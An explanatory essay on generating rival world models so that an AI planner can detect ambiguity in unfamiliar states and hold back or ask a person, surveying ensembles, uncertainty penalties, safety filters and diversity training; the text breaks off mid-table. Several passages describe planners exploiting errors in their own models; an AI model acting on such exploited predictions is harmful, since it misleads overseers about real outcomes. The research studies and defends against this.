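# Generating rival world models before an AI acts in unfamiliar states

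## Why models that fit the same data disagree in unfamiliar states

A world model predicts what follows from an action in a given state, and can be learned from data or written by hand. An AI system can use one to plan by trying out actions inside the model, comparing the predicted results and carrying out the action whose result looks best. Such a system is prone to fail when its plan leads into an unfamiliar state, meaning a state, or a state and action together, that its training data cover thinly or not at all. Many different models can fit the same data but make different predictions in unfamiliar states, so the agent acts on one of several predictions that its experience supports equally well. One proposed safeguard is to generate such rival models, use them to predict the result of the action the agent is about to take, and hold the action back or ask a person when the predictions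 disagree.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the learned part of a world model as a mapping from the current state and an action to a predicted next state and reward. An agent can chain these predictions to predict the outcome of any sequence of actions without trying it, which is the main reason to build a world model. But errors in the model become errors in the plan, and the agent can end up with behaviour that works only in the model.

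### Three models of one cart

In one example, a cart carries parts across a workshop. Its operators have recorded how far it rolls before it stops: 0.125 m from 0.5 m/s, 0.5 m from 1.0 m/s and 1.125 m from 1.5 m/s. The planner now proposes a run at 2.5 m/s, faster than anyone has driven the cart, with 5 m of free floor ahead. Three models are available.

| Model | Rule | Fit to the three records | Prediction at 2.5 m/s |
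|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stopping distance is half the speed squared, at every speed | Perfect | 3.125 m, safe |
| B | Same as A up to 2 m/s; above that the wheels slip and the distance triples | Perfect | 9.375 m, crash |
| C | Same as A, with a crash written in at exactly 2.5 m/s | Perfect | Crash |

B and C are both rivals to A because they fit the observed data as well as A does but predict something different elsewhere. B is a serious rival, since wheels do slip and the records stop short of the speed at which these might. C is contrived because it adds an exception that the data give no reason for. Anyone can write a model like C for any speed missing from the records, including 1.2 m/s, which lies between two speeds at which the cart stopped without trouble. Since B and C fit the records equally well, the reason to heed B and not C has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge about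 wheels or a preference for rules without arbitrary exceptions.

The set of models that fit the data has been called a version space since Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977), which presented a method for finding every rule consistent with a set of examples and discussed it in connection with a program that learned rules of chemical spectroscopy. In the textbook definition (Mitchell, 1997), a hypothesis *h* is consistent with the data *D* if *h*(*x*) equals the correct answer for every example *x* in *D*. The version space is the set of all hypotheses in some class *H* that are consistent with *D*.

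The choice of *H* affects how much ambiguity the agent can detect. If *H* contains A, B and C, the cart's version space contains all three. If *H* contains only rules of the form "distance is *k* times the speed squared", only *k* = 0.5 fits the records, and the agent gets no sign that rules outside *H* fit them too.

Real data are noisy and modern systems rarely look for a perfect fit, so in practice the rival models are those that predict about equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that developers set aside for testing. Two runs of such a procedure can fail differently. The paper distinguishes this from a conflict between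 the data and the intended use. If photographs of skin lesions show surgical ink beside the ones that doctors already suspected, every classifier that does well on such photographs will rely on the ink. All of them will fail alike in a clinic that uses no ink, so comparing them would not alert an agent to the problem.

The simplest case that D'Amour and colleagues give resembles the cart example. A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average time *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, and early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a *D* of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 per day with a *D* of 2 days. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with under 5%. In the simulation that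 D'Amour and colleagues ran, two parameter settings that fitted the early data identically forecast peaks that were orders of magnitude apart, and which setting the fitting routine produced depended on its starting value.

This also happens with real data. The team used genetic data from a mostly British group to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each using a different selection from clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The predictors performed about equally well on British test subjects, but their performance varied far more on other test subjects. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135, so a developer who chose the best predictor for British subjects would have learned little about which ones work well for other people.

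Neural networks are especially prone to disagreeing in unfamiliar states, because they usually have more adjustable parameters than the data can determine. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, trained 20 networks of the same design on noisy points from a wave-shaped curve, with data between −1 and 0 and between 1 and 2. The networks diverged most to the left and right of all the data. They agreed more in the gap between 0 and 1, although they had no data there either, which suggests that agreement between models can be weak evidence that they are right.

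Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. Newton's law fits those paths too. But when the team trained the network further to output the forces on the planets, its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on which slice of the data they used. The network and Newton's law therefore predict nearly the same orbits but very different forces.

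### How search leads a planner into unfamiliar states

These disagreements would matter little if an agent stayed in states where it has plenty of data, but planners tend to leave those states. Suppose the cart's planner gives faster trips a higher score. Model A predicts that the cart can stop within 5 m from any speed up to about 3.16 m/s, so 2.5 m/s looks both quick and comfortably safe. The recorded data cover only slower speeds, which score worse. The planner therefore favours speeds outside the data because their predicted scores are higher, even though the score doesn't reward danger itself.

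A second effect comes from the search itself. Many planners use the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of action sequences, uses the model to predict the result of each, keeps the most promising, and repeats the process with new samples near those. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) took published world models and executed the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round, with each round drawing 300 candidates and keeping 30. On a task that required steering through a door between two rooms, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Yet over the usual 30 rounds, the plan's result as predicted by the model kept improving.

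A longer search can keep more of the candidate plans that score well only because the model overestimates them. Limiting every action to the range in the training data helped only partly. On the door task, the share of problems that the planner solved at first but later failed fell from 52% to 37%. On a task of moving a cube with a robot arm, it stayed at 16% because the planner was combining ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

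Planning does not always have this problem. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, six lost at most 8% of the problems they had solved, while the other seven lost between 14% and 68%. The worst figures reflect incorrect data as well as sparse data. In the door task, some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images, and the failing plans relied on this mismatch.

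Hansen and Wang (2026) provide better evidence linking errors to thin data. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, they trained a world model on video from 200 simulated control tasks and mapped where its predictions went wrong. The errors were concentrated where the training data was sparse, especially near the edge of the states it covered. When shown a maze with a new layout, the model could put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze from its training set. In Pong, it could make the ball jump back into play after a point. The predicted video stayed smooth and plausible even when it was wrong, so its appearance did not signal the errors.

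Developers often train world models on expert demonstrations, but a planner picks actions for their predicted score, whether or not an expert would take them. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how even small initial errors then accumulate as the planner rolls the model forward. More experience would help, but the agent cannot always collect it. In driving, as *SAFER* (2026) points out, exploring what the model does not know means failing.

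*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the general worry into a theorem. Write *J*<sub>T</sub>(π) for the expected return of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) if the world behaves as model *T* predicts. Two models *T* and *T*′ are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

*J*<sub>T</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>T</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>T′</sub>(π′) > *J*<sub>T′</sub>(π).

Models A and B are such a pair. A ranks a run at 2.5 m/s above a run at 1.5 m/s, and B ranks them the other way round, so a planner that optimises under the wrong model picks the wrong speed. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent can vary its policy continuously. In these worlds, any two models rank some two policies in opposite orders, unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal.

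A reversal may be tiny, which makes the result less worrying. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ is the largest gap between the two models' one-step predictions, and *H* is the effective number of steps the agent looks ahead, then no reversal can exceed *H*²δ. This limit is 100δ at ten steps and 10,000δ at a hundred. A short plan with a slightly wrong model is therefore fairly safe, but in an unfamiliar state the agent has no good way of knowing δ.

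### From the tank fable to a research problem

A fable has long accompanied the proposal to look for other hypotheses that fit the data. In it, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden in a forest. The network does very well on test photographs but fails in the field because it has learned to recognise the weather. The photographers took all the tank pictures on sunny days and all the pictures of empty forest on cloudy ones.

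The tank story almost certainly never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions (in some the clue is the angle of the shadows, in others the way a roll of film was developed) and finds no primary source for any of them. The story probably grew out of a speculative question that Edward Fredkin put to researchers at a conference in the 1960s. The 1992 version by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, already uses the word "legend". The skin lesions and the genetic scores are better evidence that such failures occur. The story is still worth knowing because the people who framed the research problem used tanks as their example.

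*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives one of those framings. A person who looked through the labelled photographs would see that the labels might separate tanks from no tanks, sunny from cloudy, or bright from dim. They could then ask which distinction was intended, or produce new pictures to tell the candidates apart. A learner that could do this would be noticing an "inductive ambiguity".

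Computer scientists had long studied learners that put questions to a human, but the Arbital page explains why this may not solve the problem. Brightness is a very simple concept, so the machine probably learns it first. If the machine then treats only the brightness threshold as uncertain, it will show the user fields of random pixels at intermediate brightness. The baffled user labels them all "not a tank", and the machine sets the threshold so that only quite sunny pictures count. The user's truthful answers have made the wrong concept more precise. To avoid this, the machine had to detect that a different concept also fits the photographs. The cart's operators could make the same mistake by assuming A's form and repeating the run at 1.5 m/s until they knew the coefficient to four decimal places, which would teach them nothing about slipping.

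The page's tentative suggestion that leads most directly to rival models is to block the concept the machine has already learned and run the learning again: "Don't learn this concept, now try to learn". If the machine then learns something substantially different that fits equally well, the data were ambiguous. The difficulty is deciding what counts as substantially different. If "half the speed squared" is forbidden, the learner might return B, C, or 0.5001 times the speed squared, which is practically the same as A.

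A commenter on the page doubted that this is a learning problem. The commenter argued that a moderately capable reasoner could predict what a human would say when faced with two ways of classifying a new picture, so the real question is whether the system is motivated to ask. The reply was that a system still learning what a "user" is, or what a user wants, cannot rely on that knowledge while acquiring it. This seems right for a system's earliest and most basic concepts, but the commenter has a point about a capable system that is unsure about one cart.

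The 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, written by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed this problem first among eight topics. It called the problem "inductive ambiguity identification", a name taken from an earlier agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. The task is to build systems that detect when the training data leave an answer highly underdetermined, and that consult a human only then. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a talk on the agenda, illustrates the task with several boundaries that all separate the known positive points from the negative ones. If a new point falls on different sides of different boundaries, the system requests its label.

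Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that the existing tools could guarantee little. Learners that may answer "I don't know" when their surviving hypotheses disagree came closest, but their guarantees required the set of hypotheses to include a correct one from the start. The talk notes that this is unrealistic because the universe is too large to fit inside the learner. If no hypothesis in the cart example includes slipping, the surviving hypotheses can all predict that 2.5 m/s is safe, and the agent drives into the wall without having detected any ambiguity. The agenda also warned that many guarantees assume future cases will resemble past ones, an assumption that breaks down when the system's own behaviour affects which cases it meets, as a planner's always does.

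In the fable, the user can resolve the classifiers' disagreement because they know what a tank is. With world models, the person the agent asks may not know the answer. Whether the cart's wheels slip at 2.5 m/s, for example, depends on the rubber and the floor. If A and B disagree about this, the agent may need to take a measurement or simply run the cart more slowly.

Any version of the safeguard therefore needs a way to obtain rival models, a way to decide which of them deserve weight, and a rule for what the agent does when they disagree. The approaches below differ most in how they obtain the rivals. The simplest is to train models separately on the same data, on the assumption that they will disagree enough without further intervention. Other researchers argue that such models tend to make the same mistakes, so training has to push their predictions apart in states the data don't cover.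 A more targeted approach is to search for a model that fits the data but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly. The most cautious approach is to keep every model that is still plausible and have the agent choose the action with the best worst-case result across all of them.

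## The view that separately trained models disagree enough by themselves

The easiest way to obtain rival models is to run one training procedure several times, varying only what a developer would normally leave to chance, such as a neural network's random starting values and the selection or order of the training examples. The resulting models form an ensemble. People who rely on ensembles treat the spread of the models' predictions as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data could remove.

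### Why the members should scatter where data are thin

Training moves every model's predictions towards the recorded outcomes, so the models end up making similar predictions where records are plentiful but keep the differences from their random starts where there are none. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* that this disagreement shrinks once the agent gathers data in those unfamiliar states, so caution based on it automatically decreases.

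Many ensembles also vary the data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) gave each network its own dataset by drawing *N* records at random, with replacement, from the *N* available. Each dataset omits any given record with probability (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about 37%. Neighbouring records make up for a missing one where data are dense, but where data are sparse the omission can change the fit, so networks trained on different datasets disagree there.

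This approach takes little extra work. Five networks were enough in every experiment that Chua and colleagues ran, and the method added no new settings to tune. Sekar and colleagues used little extra computing because they kept one large world model and trained five small networks beside it to imitate its one-step predictions.

Ensembles have two further advantages. Nobody has to guess in advance how the model might be wrong. The ensemble is also unlikely to contain anything like model C, the cart model with a crash written in at exactly the planned speed, because each member is an ordinary fit to the data and ordinary training doesn't reward exceptions of that kind. A method that searches for objections to a plan, by contrast, needs a way to rule them out.

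### Planning over an ensemble

In PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), the planner by Chua and colleagues, each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state. The width of that distribution represents randomness in the world, which more data cannot remove. Only differences between the networks count as epistemic uncertainty. If the cart's floor is sometimes dusty, for example, every network might predict a stopping distance of 3.1 m give or take 0.3 m. The networks would then agree, and the 0.3 m would be noise.

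To judge a sequence of actions, PETS starts 20 imaginary copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to one of the five networks. It then moves every particle forward step by step, drawing each next state from the assigned network's distribution. In one version a particle keeps the same network throughout, on the reasoning that the true laws of the world do not change halfway through a plan. The sequence's score is the reward averaged over the *P* particles and summed over the steps:

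score = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (1/*P*) Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *r*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

PETS uses the cross-entropy method to search for a high-scoring sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and plans again from the resulting state. After each trial, it retrains the networks on all the data recorded so far.

The main result in 2018 was that PETS needed far less data than two leading methods that learned without a world model. On a simulated two-legged runner called half-cheetah, it used an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best, followed by a single probabilistic network and then an ensemble whose members ignored noise. This suggests that modelling the noise mattered at least as much as having several models on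 these tasks.

PETS averages over its models, so disagreement among them does not by itself make it cautious. Suppose that training on the cart's records gave four versions of model A and one of model B, in which the wheels slip. A run scores its speed if the cart stops in time and −*c* if it crashes. At 2.5 m/s, the cart stops in time under the four versions of A but crashes under B, so the average score is (4 × 2.5 − *c*)/5, or 2 − *c*/5. At 1.5 m/s, it stops in time under all five models, so the average is 1.5. The planner therefore picks the faster run whenever *c* is below 2.5.

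The same spread can even lead a planner to take more risks. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a planner that trains each ensemble member on its own resampled data. When it acts, it scores a sequence by the most favourable member, so that it tries things that might turn out well. When it estimates how good a state is, it uses the median member and gives less weight to forecasts on which the members differ. The designer of an ensemble still has to decide how the agent responds to disagreement.

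### Making disagreement costly

PETS can tolerate some optimism because it keeps collecting experience, which shows when a prediction was wrong. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, so no later observation corrects the model. Two methods from 2020 dealt with this by discouraging the agent from entering uncertain states.

MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced, subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward:

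*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *u* is an estimate of how wrong the model may be about action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty is penalized. The agent then learns in the model as usual, but with *r̃* in place of *r*.

The argument for this penalty starts from the fact that a policy's return in the model differs from its real return only through errors in single steps. If no reward is larger than *r*<sub>max</sub> and each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, an error in one step can distort the rest of the run by at most *r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ) times its size. Now suppose that *u* is never smaller than the model's true one-step error. With λ = γ*r*<sub>max</sub>/(1 − γ), the penalty removes at least as much as the errors could have added, and the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. The policy π̂ that is best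 under the penalised reward then satisfies, for every other policy π,

*J*<sub>real</sub>(π̂) ≥ *J*<sub>real</sub>(π) − 2λ*U*(π)

where *U*(π) is the discounted total of *u* along π's path through the model. The learned policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to states the model predicts reliably, including, most likely, the one that produced the records.

This guarantee depends on *u* never falling below the true error, and no practical method ensures that. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate had no theoretical backing. The theoretical λ also produces large penalties. With rewards up to 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 99, so a one-step error of 0.01 would carry a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest reward available. In practice, Yu and colleagues set λ by hand.

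Their estimate of *u* was not disagreement, either. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes MOPO-style methods as typically measuring how far the ensemble's members differ, but the original MOPO used the largest standard deviation that any single member predicted. That is a doubtful choice on its face, because Chua and colleagues had warned that a network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values far from the data. Yu and colleagues did test a penalty on disagreement as well, using the largest distance between any member's prediction and the ensemble's average. These are the average returns:

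| Simulated task | No penalty | Penalty on disagreement | Penalty on predicted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, same task as in the data | 6,409 | 6,449 | 6,406 |
| Half-cheetah, told to jump | −981 | 3,577 | 4,017 |
| Four-legged "ant", told to run at 30° | 19 | 2,256 | 2,531 |

In the last two rows, the records came from robots rewarded for running forwards, and the new tasks led the agent into states that the records covered poorly. Agents succeeded on these tasks with either penalty and failed without one, while neither penalty mattered on the familiar task. The results of the jumping agents trained without a penalty also varied enormously between training runs. This is good evidence that an ordinary ensemble gives a useful warning, although disagreement did worse than the cruder measure on both unfamiliar tasks.

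The penalty gave only limited help. When Yu and colleagues had the ant run at 45°, MOPO scored 2,571, against 3,169 for the best run in the records. At 60° it scored 841 against 1,954, and at 90° it scored below zero. A penalty can discourage the agent from relying on bad predictions, but the task also needs good predictions, which a penalty can't supply.

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later compared several ensemble penalties with the model's true errors. The penalties were good at identifying wrong predictions and worse at identifying states far from the data. Detecting wrong predictions matters more for a safeguard, because a model can be right about a state absent from its training data, and stopping the AI there would gain nothing.

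The penalty is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses it to help train policies for real robots. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose MOPO as the representative defence against errors in predicted dynamics in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), their survey of 163 works.

### Treating disagreement as a wall

The other method of 2020 draws a hard line. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained four networks that differed in their starting weights and in the order of their training batches. For each state and action they computed the largest distance between any two members' predictions:

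disc(*s*, *a*) = max<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> ‖*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *f*<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*, *a*)‖

If this disagreement exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the state and action as unknown. An imagined run that reaches such a pair moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a penalty of κ at every further step. The agent learns its policy inside this altered model, so it learns to avoid states and actions where the members disagree. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls MOReL the canonical method for constraining a model in this way.

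MOReL gave the best average result in 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robot and dataset, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. Comparing agents trained with and without the HALT rule gives better evidence of the value of disagreement. Without the rule, the agent did well at first, but on three of the four robots its real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, because it had begun to exploit the model's errors. With the rule, performance rose almost steadily, and the return inside the altered model never went far above the real return.

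Yu and colleagues argued that the gentler penalty is better because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states. The results that Kidambi and colleagues reported on 12 shared datasets don't settle whether it is better. MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, but MOPO scored higher on all four half-cheetah datasets.

MOReL's theory and practice differ in what they count as known. In the theory, a state-action pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α. A pair without that guarantee is unknown, even if the model predicts it correctly. In practice, a pair is treated as known by default, unless the four networks disagree about it. Pairs on which the networks all make the same mistake are therefore treated as known.

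### Using disagreement to decide what to learn

For an agent that may experiment, disagreement also shows where an experiment would be most informative. Plan2Explore, the method of Sekar and colleagues, rewards an agent for reaching states on which its *K* small networks differ:

*D*(*s*, *a*) = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> (μ<sub>*k*</sub> − μ̄)²

In this formula μ<sub>*k*</sub> is the *k*-th network's prediction and μ̄ is the average of all the predictions. The justification comes from information theory, where the information an observation is expected to give about the right model equals the uncertainty of the ensemble's pooled prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions. These networks all assume the same fixed amount of noise, so the second term is constant, and the first grows as their predictions move apart. A merely noisy event stops being attractive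 after a while, because every network learns to predict the same average outcome.

The agent uses its learned world model to plan towards states where predictions disagree, so it can seek out unfamiliar states before visiting them. Sekar and colleagues tested it on 20 simulated control tasks. While exploring, it saw only small camera images and received no task reward. When later given a task, it nearly matched Dreamer, an agent that had received the reward throughout. In the half-cheetah world, it also learned to run backwards and flip, which a Dreamer agent with experience only of running forwards could not do.

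An agent with a safeguard could use the same measure to choose what to ask or test. If the cart's models disagree about what happens at 2.5 m/s, someone can run the cart slightly faster than usual, with plenty of free floor, to find out which models to discard.

Some planners now use one model instead of several. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, trained a single world model that produces a different possible future each time it runs, and used the variance across several futures in place of ensemble disagreement. Their planner adds a bonus for uncertain futures, so that a robot looks where a hidden goal might be. On tasks with partly hidden surroundings, its success rate was up to 22% better than that of a model that predicts a single future. This method takes less compute than an ensemble and suits a robot that cannot see inside a drawer. But it is a weaker source of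 rival models, because all the futures come from one set of learned rules.

### Vetoing a robot's actions

The use closest to the proposed safeguard is a filter that checks each action before a robot carries it out. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe for robots that work from camera images. They first showed why a filter needs a measure of uncertainty. A simulated car had to avoid two areas, one of which it never entered in the training data. The world model predicted that if the car drove into that area, it would jump to a safe spot outside, so a filter that relied on the prediction would have allowed the car to enter.

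Because the imagined spot looked perfectly ordinary, checking the predicted state for strangeness would not have helped. UNISafe therefore measures uncertainty on the step that leads there. An ensemble predicts the result of the step, and the filter computes

*u* = *H*(pooled prediction) − average of *H*(each member's prediction)

where *H* is a form of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all members predict the same wide range of outcomes, *u* is zero. If each confidently predicts a different outcome, *u* is large. This is the same subtraction that justifies Plan2Explore, used here to keep the robot away.

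The filter counts a state as a failure if the model predicts a recognised accident or if *u* exceeds a threshold ε. It then uses the world model to calculate how close the robot would come to failure from each state, even if it acted as safely as possible from then on. When a proposed action would leave too little margin, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps the robot safest. This lets the robot turn back while it can still avoid the uncertain region.

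Seo and colleagues chose ε using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out data. It ensures that familiar steps stay below ε with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This limits false alarms but not how often dangerous steps also stay below ε, because nobody has examples of unfamiliar steps to calibrate on. In three vision-based tasks, including one in which a person remotely controlled a Franka robot arm to pull blocks from a Jenga tower, the filter detected risky situations early and steered back to familiar ones.

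In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), two of the three authors, Seo and Bajcsy, deliberately search near the learned model for the plausible outcome that would be worst for the robot, rather than relying on separately trained models to disagree. A safety filter built on this search cut a Franka arm's failure rate from 44% to 13%. Using the same search to choose between actions proposed by a learned policy raised the arm's success rate from 35% to 70%. The search is designed to reject outcomes unlike anything in the training data, so it seems better suited to hidden factors that vary within the data, such as the oil on a spatula, than to events missing from the data, such as a wheel slipping for the first time.

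### What an ensemble of cart models would show

The cart example gives a reason to search for rival models deliberately. Suppose its operators fit five models of the form "distance is *k* times the speed squared", and small measurement errors give values for *k* of 0.498, 0.499, 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. The table compares this ensemble at 2.5 m/s with one in which model B replaces the model with *k* = 0.500. The comparison uses a reward equal to the speed, a λ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5 m.

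| At 2.5 m/s | Five versions of A | Four versions of A, plus B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted stopping distances | 3.11 to 3.14 m | 3.11 to 3.14 m, and 9.375 m |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 m | 2.8 m |
| Largest gap between two members | 0.025 m | 6.26 m |
| Reward minus λ times the standard deviation | 2.495 | 1.1 |
| Verdict under the threshold | Known | Unknown |

With B in the ensemble, the penalised reward falls below the roughly 1.5 that a run at 1.5 m/s would earn, and the threshold rule halts the plan. Without B, both rules allow a run that may end in the wall, and adding a thousand more versions of A would not change that. If the wheels do slip, the error is 6.25 m, over 600 times the standard deviation that was meant to indicate it.

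A supporter of ensembles can fairly answer that nobody would use such rigid models. Neural networks are far more flexible, and the 20 networks that Madras and colleagues trained on a wave-shaped curve gave predictions that spread apart on both sides of the data. Networks trained on the cart's records would probably disagree at 2.5 m/s too. That disagreement could be enough to make the agent stop, even if none of them predicted a slip.

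This answer works as long as the networks are free to differ, but developers often have good reason to restrict them. Kidambi and colleagues note, for example, that physics-based representations can give better guarantees that a model will generalise, although their own networks had no physics built in. If the operators built the braking law into every network, predictions would improve at ordinary speeds, but the networks would almost entirely agree at 2.5 m/s, whether or not the wheels grip at that speed. Even without such a restriction, the networks share the same data, design and training method, and differ only by chance. Chance may produce a model in which the wheels slip, but an operator who wants one in the ensemble has to write it in or train the networks to differ.

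## The view that rivals must be trained to disagree

Networks that differ only by chance can still share a mistake. In ordinary training, when several features of the data predict the right answer equally well, a network tends to learn the simplest one and ignore the others, which researchers call simplicity bias. This bias affects every run, so a network trained from a new random start usually learns the same explanation. The proposed remedy is to reward models during training for making different predictions in states that the data don't cover. Nearly all the experiments on this remedy use classifiers, mostly of images, rather than world models.

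### Why separate runs repeat one mistake

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a test that Shah and colleagues devised in 2020. Each picture combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In the training pictures, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to tell the two classes apart. Shah and colleagues tried larger networks, standard regularization, adversarial training and ensembles. Every model relied only on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change its predictions.

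This happens because each training step changes a network according to the errors it still makes. Once the network can label every training picture correctly from the digit alone, its errors almost vanish, so further training does little to make it learn about vehicles. An ensemble of such networks will confidently agree about a picture that joins a 0 to a truck, although the training data don't determine the right answer.

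Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested the effect of training models to disagree, using photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Every waterbird in the labelled photographs had water behind it and every landbird had land, so a network could label them correctly from the background alone. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. Two separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Using a few extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because neither had learned much about birds. Two models trained to disagree reached 82.4% when the better one was chosen the same way.

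Yunis also tried to make a network learn the second explanation by blocking the first, much as the Arbital page had suggested for the tank classifier. Yunis trained a small network on the digits and vehicles, recorded the three strongest directions in each layer's weights, then trained again from scratch with those directions forbidden, and repeated this many times. In the early rounds, swapping the digits made nearly every prediction wrong and swapping the vehicles made no difference. In later rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of pictures.

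The method failed on larger image networks, where the models it produced were as similar to one another as those from ordinary separate runs. Yunis thinks each new network probably rediscovered the old features in a rearranged form. This is the problem the Arbital proposal left open, of how to decide what counts as a substantially different concept. Most researchers have tried to solve it by comparing the models' predictions rather than their internals.

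### Two ways to reward different answers

The main methods share one objective. Training looks for models *h*<sub>1</sub>, …, *h*<sub>*K*</sub> that minimise

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *L*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>) + α × average over pairs of *A*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Here *L* is a model's error on the labelled data, *A* measures how much two models agree on unlabelled examples from the new setting, and α sets the weight of the second term. The models are all trained to fit the labelled data but to disagree on the unlabelled examples, so nobody has to know the right answers for those. For example, if all the labelled cows stand on grass and all the labelled camels on sand, an unlabelled photograph of a cow in a desert pushes one model to classify by animal and the other by background.

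DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains several small output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network. Simply rewarding different answers would have an obvious loophole. One head could learn the background and the other could give exactly the opposite answer on every unlabelled picture, so that they disagreed completely while relying on the same feature. DivDis therefore rewards statistical independence:

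*A*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>) = *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *p*(*ŷ*<sub>1</sub>, *ŷ*<sub>2</sub>) ‖ *p*(*ŷ*<sub>1</sub>) *p*(*ŷ*<sub>2</sub>) )

This quantity, the mutual information, compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were unrelated. It is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. With two equally common classes, it reaches its maximum of one bit whether the heads always agree or always differ. Another term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled example.

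DivDis then selects the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, normally 16, and a person labels them to determine which head to use. On the digits and vehicles, a single label was enough. With four labels, DivDis did better on the bird photographs and a set of celebrity portraits than two other methods did with 128. On a large medical dataset, it recognised tumours in tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital with 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the next best method.

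Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, reward opposite answers instead. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model in the ordinary way and then a second one against it, because training both at once proved unstable. For a question with answers 0 and 1, the agreement on one unlabelled example is

*A* = −log( *p*<sub>1</sub>(0) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1) *p*<sub>2</sub>(0) )

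where *p*<sub>1</sub>(0) is the probability that the first model gives to answer 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the two answers differ if each model draws its answer at random from its own prediction. If one model is 90% sure of 0 and the other 90% sure of 1, the bracket is 0.82 and the penalty 0.20. If both are 90% sure of 0, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty 1.71.

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT with unlabelled examples from the test setting and with examples from elsewhere. For the digits and vehicles, the examples from elsewhere were photographs of frogs, cats and other things that were neither cars nor trucks. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two models.

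| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, examples from the test setting | D-BAT, examples from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a garment | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
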